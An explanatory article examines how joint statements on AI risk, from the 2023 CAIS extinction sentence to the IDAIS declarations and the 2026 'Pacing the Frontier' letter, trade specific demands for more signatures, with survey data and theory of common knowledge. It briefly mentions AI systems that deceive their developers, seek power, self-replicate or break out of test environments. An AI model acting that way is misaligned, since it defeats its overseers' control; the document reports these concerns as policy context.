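# Lowest-common-denominator wording in joint statements on AI risk

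## The statements and how their wording is settled

A joint statement is a short public text that many people sign. Since 2023, scientists, company executives, employees and public figures have published a series of joint statements on the risks of artificial intelligence, which in their view range from AI-assisted crime to human extinction. Signatories often disagree about how large the risk is and what governments or companies should do. Because they all endorse the same words, the drafters have to leave some of those disagreements out. Critics call the result lowest-common-denominator wording, meaning that the drafters have cut it back to what the least willing signatory will accept.

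Probably the best-known example is also the shortest. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), published in the New York Times that day, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, also signed. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) also listed a former president of Estonia, professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology,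 and noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. The organisers verified signatories by email or personal contact.

The organisers set out two aims in the preamble on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page. A succinct statement should make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, which they find hard to do. It should also create "common knowledge" of how many experts take those risks seriously, so that each expert knows it and knows that the others know it. In a launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers also hoped to move extinction risk further into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can hold in public without seeming eccentric. None of these aims is a policy, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) listed on the same day what the statement did not specify: which risks, how severe, how to reduce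 them, and who should do it.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose that the statement was kept short to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about particular risks or remedies. A "very large menu of 30 potential interventions", he said, would have diluted the message. He also told Fortune that longer statements can bury their core message and that "people might object to small details" (Meyer 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). He hoped that work on actual policies would follow.

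Worries about dilution and objection justify different texts. With dilution, the worry is that readers will lose the main point in a long list, which is a reason to avoid thirty measures but hardly a reason to avoid one. With objection, even a single measure may have to be left out if enough of the people whose names matter would refuse to sign. The Statement on Superintelligence of 2025 demands a prohibition in only about thirty words, so a short text can still be highly specific, meaning that it rules out many positions and actions. The CAIS statement rules out very few. Someone who wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI can sign it, and so can someone who wants only a larger research budget. The Columbia Journalism Review likewise explained the statement's 22 words by saying that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it.

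### The later statements

Five months after the CAIS statement, a smaller group held the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), closed meetings of Chinese, Western and other scientists that end in a signed statement. Bengio convened it at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the former Baidu president Ya-Qin Zhang. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop that meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series. The forum began as a project of the research non-profit FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's account, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

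Each meeting has had a theme. The Oxford meeting, held just before the first AI Safety Summit, was about coordinated action by governments (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). In Beijing, in March 2024, the participants discussed red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that AI systems must never have or show. In Venice that September, they discussed how to enforce those red lines and called AI safety a "global public good". The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive their developers and might escape human control. The London meeting of April 2026 was about criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors who use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks (Tsinghua IIIS, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026).

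The Statement on Superintelligence came from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that also organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* dates the statement to October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks) until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026) wrote the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which the institute's site dates to March 2026. Hardin names Hinton, Bengio and Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and evangelical leaders. Hardin names no head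 of a leading AI company, whereas three signed the CAIS statement.

Employees of those companies published the newest text, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July 2026. They describe automated AI research as close and possibly hard to control, and ask the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down now. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) recorded 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, in a plain-text copy of the statement's site, and Willison (2026) gave the figure as 1,324 on 2 August. Nearly half of the first-day signatories worked at Anthropic. Using staff totals from LinkedIn, Andrew Trask calculated that roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The blogger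 Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reprinted that tally in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and added that senior people were over-represented.

The table gives each count with its date because several lists kept growing. The Beijing, Venice and later Shanghai figures come from the series' own site, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, as it stood in March 2026. The earlier Shanghai figure comes from Pandaily's *AI 'Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025*.

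| Statement | Date | Who signed, and how many | Demand and addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS statement | 30 May 2023 | AI scientists, heads of three leading AI companies, public figures; more than 350 (30 May 2023) | Treat extinction risk from AI as a global priority; no addressee |
| IDAIS Oxford | October 2023 | Chinese and Western scientists and governance experts; 19 (31 October 2023) | Governments: registration and audits of advanced models. Developers: a third of AI research spending on safety |
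| IDAIS Beijing | March 2024 | As above, with heads of Chinese AI companies; 24 (March 2026) | Governments and developers: five red lines and the means to enforce them |
| IDAIS Venice | September 2024 | As above, with former officials; 31 (March 2026) | States: emergency agreements, safety requirements for developers, research on verification |
| IDAIS Shanghai | July 2025 | Scientists, governance experts, company staff; 21 (July 2025), 32 (March 2026) | Developers: safety evaluations. International community: verifiable red lines |
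| IDAIS London | April 2026 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang and other participants | States, above all the US and China: joint prevention of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | Scientists, politicians, religious leaders, artists; "hundreds" (at launch) | A conditional prohibition on superintelligence; no addressee |
| Pacing the Frontier | 28 July 2026 | Employees of AI companies; 1,134 (28 July 2026), 1,324 (2 August 2026) | US government: support for tools to pace AI development |

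### Circulated and negotiated texts

CAIS settled on the text of its statement, then circulated it for people to sign or decline. According to Roose, it went first to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and then to several of the large AI companies, where some employees signed. The Future of Life Institute presumably did much the same, since hundreds of people cannot easily redraft a sentence together.

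Most people who receive a circulated text can accept or refuse it but cannot amend it. If they refuse, the organisers lose a name and the wording stays the same. The organisers therefore remove content while they are still drafting, based on what they predict the people they want would refuse. Hendrycks's remark about small details is a prediction of this kind. Such predictions can be wrong in either direction. A drafter who overestimates how timid possible signatories are will drop a demand they would have accepted, and nobody will find out because the demand was never circulated.

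*Pacing the Frontier* is a more mixed case. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. But Altman told reporters the day after publication that OpenAI had helped to shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). At least one company with a large stake in the outcome thus helped to shape a text that most of its signatories could only accept or decline. Axios does not report which phrases OpenAI changed.

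Outside readers have tried to work out what the drafters gave up. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, found the language "notably careful and slightly vague" and suggested that it might reflect the unsettled state of US policy. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Mowshowitz thought the letter was signable because the drafters asked for preparation and left intervention for later, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and did not spell out the full danger. He thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. He also read a phrase about building on existing work to monitor new models as a pitch to the White House. If he is right, drafters choose wording to suit the addressee as well as the signatories. Nate Soares of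 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the letter too soft, supposed that the companies' communications teams had fought over the wording. Mowshowitz and Soares were both inferring this from the finished text.

Some of the content lost from the shared wording appears in personal comments on the site, which 76 signatories had left by 29 July. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis. Both endorsed the same request, and its wording alone does not show how far apart their views are.

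A small invited group negotiates and writes each IDAIS statement at a meeting of two to four days. In Beijing, the scientists arrived at their red lines at the end of the first day and presented them to Chinese officials and company heads on the second, according to FAR.AI's report *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In Venice, they spent the first half of the event on the statement and then showed it to policy experts, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. The London participants drafted and signed theirs within three days at the Royal Society, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

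At a meeting like this, a statement loses content when a participant objects and the others would rather weaken a sentence than lose a signature. But the objector is present and has to give a reason, so the others can answer it or offer wording that keeps part of the demand, which they can't do with a stranger who ignores an email. The organisers also affect the content before the meeting begins, because their choice of whom to invite determines which objections anyone will raise. All of this is inferred from the procedure. FAR.AI's reports give the timetable and the final proposals but no earlier drafts, so they don't show which sentences the scientists weakened or dropped.

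A group that meets again can also postpone points it cannot settle. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories in Beijing described their red lines as a "non-exhaustive list" and promised to extend it at later dialogues. Six months later, in Venice, many of the same people took up enforcement. The 22-word statement of May 2023 had no follow-up of this kind.

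Translation can also change the wording. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the Oxford statement in English and Chinese. In the English version, the signatories believe that AI "may" pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades, while the verb in the Chinese version is closer to "will".

The two methods are harder to tell apart once a meeting is over. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined the Venice meeting on its second day, when the scientists already had a statement to present, and her name is on it. The Shanghai list grew from 21 names to 32. Some late signatories could probably only accept or reject finished wording, like the people CAIS had emailed.

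Bengio, Russell and Zhang signed the 22-word CAIS statement and, five months later, the Oxford text, which called for mandatory registration of powerful models and a third of research budgets. They were clearly willing to sign something stronger than the CAIS statement. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the first text but not the second, which has 19 signatories. This fits what Meyer suspected in May 2023, that the CAIS statement's lack of detail had attracted the company leaders because it left their future options open. It does not prove that they would have refused to sign the Oxford text, since IDAIS chose its own guests.

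The general critique is that the more people a statement has to satisfy, the less it rules out, until it commits its signatories to almost nothing. One reply is that even a statement that says little makes private worry public, so worried people learn how many others share their concern. The other is that this public knowledge gives officials, scientists and companies political cover to take contestable action on the risk.

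## The argument that wide agreement weakens the text

The more positions and actions a text rules out, the more specific it is. In Beijing, the IDAIS signatories asked companies that develop AI and governments that fund it to spend "at least one third" of their research and development budgets on safety. A developer that spends a tenth is not doing what they asked, and a scientist who thinks a tenth is enough cannot honestly sign.

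A text can be short or general and still be specific. The Beijing red line against AI systems that copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance" is 17 words long, five fewer than the CAIS statement, but rules out much more. It is also general, since it opens with "No AI system" and so applies to every system in every country. It therefore excludes far more than a rule about one company's chatbot would.

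An ambiguous phrase makes a text less specific because it has two or more distinct readings, and a signatory can pick whichever excludes the least. The word "alongside" in the CAIS statement is an example. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities' study of survey answers, lists three readings: AI might be just as important as pandemics and nuclear war, in roughly the same class, or merely one item in a wider portfolio of risks.

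The critics' argument depends on three premises, for which the evidence is uneven: each group added to a statement can veto some of its content, agreement with what remains reveals little, and the soft wording misleads readers.

### Whether each added group costs content

The veto premise has a well-known counterpart in the study of international cooperation. In a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic, the political scientist Arild Underdal proposed the "law of the least ambitious program". Under this law, when all significant parties have to agree and they judge a measure only on its own merits, they will get no further than "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". According to Hovi and Sprinz's *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), the law assumes that decisions require unanimity and that each party weighs the consequences it expects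 and cares only about its own gains. Underdal accepted that arguments, side-payments or pressure can move a reluctant party. In 1998 he also narrowed the law to pivotal parties, meaning those the others cannot do without. Even a superpower may not be pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on climate change came into force although the United States had repudiated it.

The assumption that everyone must agree fits open letters badly, because an organiser can publish one without the people who refuse to sign. In an invented example, an organiser has 100 possible signers and three draft texts. All 100 would sign a statement that AI risk is a priority, 60 would sign a demand for mandatory audits, and 20 would sign a demand for a ban. The organiser has to publish the first text to get all 100 names, but can publish the demand for audits if 60 names are enough.

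Suppose the 40 people who refuse the audit text include the heads of three large AI companies, and the organiser thinks nobody will notice a statement without them. Those three then limit the other 97 to the weakest text. But the organiser could add 500 more people who accept audits without weakening the text. So the premise seems to hold only for signatories the organiser regards as indispensable, which is roughly Underdal's own correction of 1998.

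The example also assumes that anyone who would sign a strong text would sign a weaker one, which is not always true. Hovi and Sprinz describe a body of three members, each with a veto. The most ambitious member prefers no agreement to either of the weaker proposals, while the other two prefer the ambitious proposal to no agreement. The ambitious member therefore vetoes both weaker proposals, and the strongest one is likely to pass. A scientist at a closed meeting who would rather have no statement than sign a bland one has the same kind of leverage, if the others want that scientist's name.

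### The IDAIS texts as a test

The IDAIS statements are fairly specific despite their signatories' wide differences in nationality and politics, so such differences alone are not enough to make a text vague. In 2024, the Beijing signatories drew five red lines against AI systems that replicate or improve themselves without approval, seek power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about any of this. They wanted governments to register models above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and to make access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. They also put the burden of proof on developers.

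Several of the red lines nevertheless depend on words that the signatories left undefined. An AI system should not "unduly" increase its power, "substantially" help someone to design a weapon, or cause "serious" financial losses. Almost any developer could argue that its system had done none of these things. The signatories had therefore agreed that there should be red lines, but not exactly where to draw them. They evidently knew this, because they called for methods to "operationalize" the red lines before there was a real risk of any system crossing them.

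IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Venice, September 2024) proposed an international body to ensure that states adopt model registration, disclosure and "tripwires". Developers of the most capable models would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe, before deploying them. Futurism found the statement strong on remedies but "relatively vague" about what the risks were and how they might come about. The CAIS statement, by contrast, names an outcome but no remedy.

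Two published copies of the Venice recommendations differ in how demanding they are. Gardels (2024), in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, printed them for Noema, the magazine of the institute that hosted the meeting. In his version, new research funds should eventually reach "a third of AI research and development". In the copy held by AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, they should grow to "a significant fraction" of it. If Gardels had an earlier draft, somebody replaced a specific target with a vaguer one. But the AGORA copy is more demanding on safety cases. It requires "a quantitative analysis" that would convince the scientific community, whereas in Gardels's version developers should show a low probability of harm in a transparent way. Neither copy shows which wording came first, but in either order the editing weakened one passage and strengthened the other.

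In Shanghai in July 2025, the IDAIS participants wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from an organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, notes that earlier IDAIS statements had placed the risks largely in the future. Someone who thinks deceptive AI is still hypothetical could have signed a warning about the future, but not this claim about the present. Much of the rest of the Shanghai statement repeated earlier demands, such as safety assurance from developers.

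The London participants went further in April 2026, forecasting that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain access to "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year. Anyone who thought this was five years off could not sign. The participants also wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds for testing models and delaying their release, and to set those thresholds in a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary commitments alone.

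The forecast is the most specific sentence in the statement, but it is hard to know what would count as it coming true. A footnote in the English text on Tsinghua AIR's site defines "non-state actors", but the participants defined neither "minimal capacity" nor the state-level capabilities they had in mind. The official Chinese translation on the same site describes actors with extremely limited resources, while the English news item from Tsinghua IIIS has "minimal technical capacity". A rich criminal gang with no programmers would fit the news item's description but not the Chinese one.

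The IDAIS texts may have as much substance as they do because the groups behind them were small and invited. The first four have between 19 and 32 signatories each. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, has the support of more than 300 prominent signatories and over 90 organisations. Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang named five red lines in the Beijing statement. They also signed the *Global Call*, which urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but doesn't endorse any in particular. The organisers left the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. They use the critics' phrase favourably, describing red lines as "the lowest common denominator" on which states can agree.

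Still, the number of signatories can't be the whole explanation. The Statement on Superintelligence has hundreds of signatories, from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, and demands a prohibition. Commercial interests don't always keep red lines out either. According to the list on the IDAIS site, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed the Beijing red lines, though words like "unduly" will have made that easier. The wording probably depends more on whose refusal to sign the organisers are willing to accept.

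### How much agreement with a weak text reveals

Rethink Priorities (2023) put the CAIS statement to 2,407 US adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, a few days after its publication, and adjusted the answers to match the national population. It estimated that 59 per cent of adults agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. It also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26 per cent and the median 15 per cent, but the most common answer was about 1 per cent.

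Agreement with the statement is a poor guide to how worried people are. In the same poll, an estimated 68 per cent of adults worried "only a little bit" or not at all about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives. Since 59 per cent agreed with the statement, at least 27 per cent must have agreed while worrying little or not at all, which is nearly half of those who agreed. The researchers warned that people who agree might not support specific policies. They added that people who reject the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war might still support measures that reduce the risk.

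A signature also does not show how the signatory thinks extinction would happen. A professor of AI complained in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* that the signatories had offered no tangible scenario, only "a generic sense of alarm". The Center for AI Safety listed eight categories of risk elsewhere on its website, but the professor could not see how any of them except weaponisation would lead to extinction.

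Yet the statement has enough content for a quarter of the public to reject it. In a follow-up survey with a new sample, Rethink Priorities asked people to explain their answers. About 31 per cent disagreed with the statement. Of these, 36 per cent mentioned other priorities (often climate change), 23.4 per cent did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6 per cent thought that AI was not a threat yet. These positions are coherent, and most of them are incompatible with the statement. Some of the disagreement may be about the word "alongside", though. One respondent objected that AI was "not nuclear war bad", which is a reason to disagree only if "alongside" implies that the risks are equal. Two people with the same opinion of AI could therefore give opposite answers because they read the word differently.

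In a more recent survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked a very different group about the same sentence. The group was the audience of a talk Soares gave at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered both before and after. Before the talk, 93 per cent of these 89 agreed with the CAIS statement, but 43 per cent put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment below 40 per cent, so at least 36 per cent did both.

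After the talk, the median estimate had risen from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band, while agreement had risen only from 93 to 96 per cent. Strong agreement had risen more, from 73 to 85 per cent. A petition would have missed most of this change, because people can only sign or not sign.

The 93 per cent figure cannot be generalised to any wider public, because people who spend an evening at a talk with that title have selected themselves, and some may have felt pressure to agree. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70 per cent of 1,001 US voters agreed with the same sentence, and a 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The dates and methods differ, but the range is wide enough to suggest that the sentence separates people who give AI risk a high priority from people who don't. Agreement with it shows much less about how large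 people think the risk is, or what they want done. The premise holds for those two questions, which are the ones a policymaker would most like answered.

### Whether soft wording misleads readers

Nate Soares made the case for the third premise in July 2026, when he went through *Pacing the Frontier* clause by clause. He began with the opening sentence, in which the signatories write that a better future with AI "is not guaranteed". He thought this was a strange way to describe a field whose experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20 per cent or above 90 per cent. He argued that engineers with similar doubts about a bridge would not start by praising the commutes it could make possible. Mowshowitz, who reprinted the criticism and answered most of it, agreed that the opening sentence was the softest in the letter.

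Soares next criticized the wording of the claim that society "may need the option to buy time". He welcomed the admission but called "may need" weaselly, while accepting that such phrases are a standard concession to get signatures. The phrase does rule out very little, since only someone certain that the option will never be useful has to reject it. Soares objected to "pace" for a similar reason, and the word does cover anything from a slight delay to a long halt. Mowshowitz defended "pace" as a strong choice.

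Soares's most serious objection was to the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of present problems, such as AI models that break out of a test environment and hack a company, while many signatories had in mind future systems that replicate, escape control and displace humanity. Mowshowitz wrote that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and that the drafters had been right to make it so.

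Soares proposed that the signatories ask instead for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred this version, but thought it would have lost too many signatories. He placed the letter on the Pareto frontier between content and signatures, meaning that nobody could have made it stronger without losing some. The comments he reprinted partly support him. One OpenAI employee who signed, posting as viemccoy, wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping." But Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Some signatories would clearly have accepted stronger wording and others would not, but Mowshowitz had no count of either group.

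If he is right about the signatures, the soft wording was necessary, but it could still mislead readers. Neither he nor Soares had surveyed readers, and the available evidence is mixed. Mowshowitz complained that many opponents had ignored the difference between preparing to slow AI development and slowing it now, so they read the letter as stronger than it was. Peter Wildeford, a sympathetic reader, said it almost seemed like "a call for help". Soares's worry that the wording will leave readers complacent is plausible, but it did not have that effect on these readers.

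### Agreement without shared reasons

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) defends agreements that leave deep disagreements unresolved, which he calls incompletely theorized. People can agree to protect endangered species, for example, although some believe in duties to nature, some care about stable ecosystems and others hope for new medicines. They need to agree on a decision and perhaps a modest reason for it, but not on a theory. Sunstein thinks judges who disagree about first principles decide cases together this way, and that doing so lets them show each other respect.

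This defence works better for some joint statements than for others. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for US support for an international effort to build certain tools, and people signed it for different reasons. In comments on its site, Leo Gao feared a "deadly race", while Christian Ryan of Anthropic thought a US-supported effort was essential to the liberties of the free world. On Sunstein's view, they did not need to settle which risks were "emerging". The vagueness of "pace" is a bigger problem, because that word is part of the request.

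The CAIS statement is an agreement on a broad principle, and Sunstein is more wary of such agreements. People who all favour racial equality can still disagree about affirmative action. He observes that when legislators agree only that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable", officials who were not parties to the agreement have to decide what those words mean. The CAIS statement similarly leaves others to decide what making AI risk a "global priority" would involve.

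Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, adds that people who disagree about an abstraction often do better to move to something more particular. Drafters of joint statements tend to choose more abstract wording instead. His advice would suit a proposal such as registering powerful models, which people could support because they fear extinction or cybercrime, or because they want governments to know what companies are building. It is less useful where people disagree about the remedy as well as the reasons. Unlike judges, who have to reach a decision, people who dislike a petition can also ignore it.

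Signed personal comments partly solve this problem, because the shared text can stay short and each signatory can add what it leaves out. On the *Pacing the Frontier* site, John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved. That goes further than the letter and doesn't commit the other signatories. But when the site listed 1,171 signatories, it had only 76 comments, and the people who comment are probably those most willing to speak openly. For most of the others, readers have only the shared wording as evidence of their views.

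## What a signed statement makes common knowledge

Thin wording may matter less if a statement is meant to let worried people find out about one another. The CAIS organisers had this purpose when they wrote of creating "common knowledge". The Future of Life Institute used the same phrase in the preamble to its Statement on Superintelligence, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in full in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The phrase's technical meaning is stricter than its everyday one.

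A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when every member knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who all know that their instructor will be late, although each may think that nobody else knows. If one of them tells the class, everyone also knows that everyone knows, everyone knows that too, and so on without end, which makes the lateness common knowledge. More formally, a fact A is mutual knowledge at the first level when everyone knows A, and at level m when everyone knows that it is mutual knowledge at level m − 1. A is common knowledge when it is mutual knowledge at every level.

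Nobody can think through infinitely many levels of knowing what others know. The philosopher David Lewis, who gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969, looked instead for a public event from which people could work out as many levels as they needed. Everyone has to know that the event happened, and to know from it that everyone else knows too. The event must also give everyone reason to believe the fact in question, and people must know that others would draw the same conclusions from it. A well-publicised list of names roughly meets these conditions among people who follow AI, provided they think the signatures are sincere. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" "unfortunate", because what people believe in this way may be false.

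A worry can be common knowledge even if many people do not share it and nobody has changed their mind. A sceptic who reads the CAIS list learns that Hinton is worried and may still think he is wrong. Campaigners sometimes confuse this common knowledge with consensus. The Future of Life Institute wrote of "a growing global consensus" when it announced the Statement on Superintelligence, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the center's own 2023 letter as an attempt "to establish a consensus about risks from AI". A list of signatures cannot establish a consensus, because readers see who signed but not who refused. A poll is a better way to measure consensus, and the Future of Life Institute's poll found 64 per cent agreement with its statement. But a researcher cannot learn what their own colleagues think from a poll of strangers.

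### Three worried researchers

Ana, Ben and Chloe are hypothetical researchers at the same company. Each is privately worried about AI risk but will say so in public only if sure that the other two are worried and will speak too. At first, none of them knows what the others think, so all three stay silent.

Suppose a pollster questions Ana, Ben and Chloe in confidence, then privately emails each of them that all three are worried. Their worry is now mutual knowledge. But Ana doesn't know whether Ben got an email too. If he didn't, he still has no idea what she and Chloe think, and he will keep quiet. Ana can't be sure that he will speak, so she doesn't. Ben and Chloe reason the same way.

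The pollster could add a line to each email saying that the other two have also received the result. Ana now knows that Ben knows about everyone's worry. But she does not know whether Ben's email contained the extra line. If it did not, Ben will suspect that Ana or Chloe never got the result, and will expect them to stay silent. So Ana still holds back. If the pollster added a second line saying that all three emails contained the first, Ana would have the same doubt about whether Ben's email contained the second.

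Now suppose an organiser publishes a sentence of concern, signed by all three, on a page that everyone at the company reads and knows the others read. Ana now knows that Ben is worried, that he knows she is, that he knows she knows he is, and so on.

This is still not enough to make them speak. If each expected the other two to stay silent, all three would stay silent, and their expectations would be correct. The list solves this second problem because signing is a way of speaking. But somebody has to sign first, and none of them would do that in public. The organiser can collect the signatures in confidence and promise to publish only when all three have signed, so that nobody is exposed alone. CAIS likewise spared its signatories from going first in public, because it already had hundreds of names when it published.

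People rarely insist on certainty, but they do seem to treat information differently when it is public. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) illustrates the problem with Rousseau's hunters, who would all rather catch a stag together but go after rabbits because none can rely on the rest. *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* reports a similar choice in an experiment, where participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try for a potentially higher one that they would get only if their partner did the same. More of them took the risk when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs than when a messenger told both partners or when each learned the payoffs separately.

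In his book *Rational Ritual*, the political scientist Michael Chwe explains public ceremonies as ways of creating common knowledge. He gives two cases from outside the laboratory in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* (2015), an article Henry Farrell posted on the site Good Authority. In a Mexican village, an anti-violence soap opera had no significant effect on people's attitudes when they heard it at home on a CD player, but it did when they heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. In China, members of anti-footbinding societies publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Chwe reports that the practice, which was more than 1,000 years old, then collapsed in a single generation.

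The footbinding pledges were also specific. A family that heard them knew what the other families would do, and so knew that an unbound daughter would find a husband. A reader of the CAIS statement learns that hundreds of experts think a risk deserves priority, but not what any of them will do about it.

### What several readings have in common

When a text has several readings, nobody knows which one a particular signatory had in mind, but everybody knows it was probably one of them. So only what follows from all the readings can be common knowledge, and in practice that is usually the weakest reading. In the CAIS statement, for example, "alongside" could mean that AI ranks equal to pandemics and nuclear war, or only that it belongs somewhere on the list of global priorities. The first reading implies the second, so signatories can conclude only that the others would put AI on the list.

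Lewis's last condition explains why the stronger readings don't become common knowledge. Ana may take "pace" in *Pacing the Frontier* to include a long halt, but she can't assume that Ben would read the word the same way. If she will call for a halt only when she is sure that Ben and Chloe would too, their signatures don't help her. She can now talk openly about "pacing", but she is as isolated as before on halting. The critique of weak wording therefore also limits the common-knowledge defence, because drafters who make a text ambiguous to win more signatures also reduce what readers can learn from the signatures.

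Readers have other evidence about at least the famous signatories. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". People who heard that know far more about his view than they could learn from the CAIS sentence, but the BBC asks few of the other signatories for their estimates.

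People can also come to share a false belief about what others want. Mowshowitz thinks this happened after the pause letter of March 2023. He complains that for years afterwards, opponents used the letter to claim that anyone who warned about advanced AI must have wanted that pause, which was usually untrue.

Sometimes the weakest reading of a statement is enough, because it is what people were afraid to say. A researcher in early 2023 who thought colleagues would laugh at any talk of extinction did not need to know those colleagues' exact estimates of the risk. Drafters can deliberately aim for a statement that works this way. One reader commenting on a copy of *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* on the site GreaterWrong wanted the prohibition to cover human-level AI too. Another replied that there was probably not enough consensus for that, and that the statement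 was meant to establish the narrower point that building superintelligence under current conditions would be bad.

### Anonymous signatures

Nearly a quarter of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day, 267 in all, signed anonymously. Each appears on the list only as "Anonymous" with the name of an employer. Ana can tell from an OpenAI entry that somebody there is worried, but not whether it is Ben.

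How much an anonymous signature tells an employee depends on whose support she is waiting for. Chwe imagines people who will join a march as long as a million others do, whoever they are. Similarly, for an employee who will speak up once a few hundred colleagues share her worry, an anonymous signature counts as much as a named one, if the organisers have checked it. But an employee who is waiting for a manager or a close collaborator learns almost nothing from an anonymous signature.

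An anonymous signature also shows only that a colleague is worried, while the three researchers were waiting for colleagues who were worried and would speak. The 267 anonymous signers were unwilling to be identified, at least on that day. Some may have had private reasons unrelated to their employers. Still, a colleague who reads the list could reasonably conclude that many people at these companies think it risky to speak, and might become more cautious.

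### The dispute over the Statement on Superintelligence

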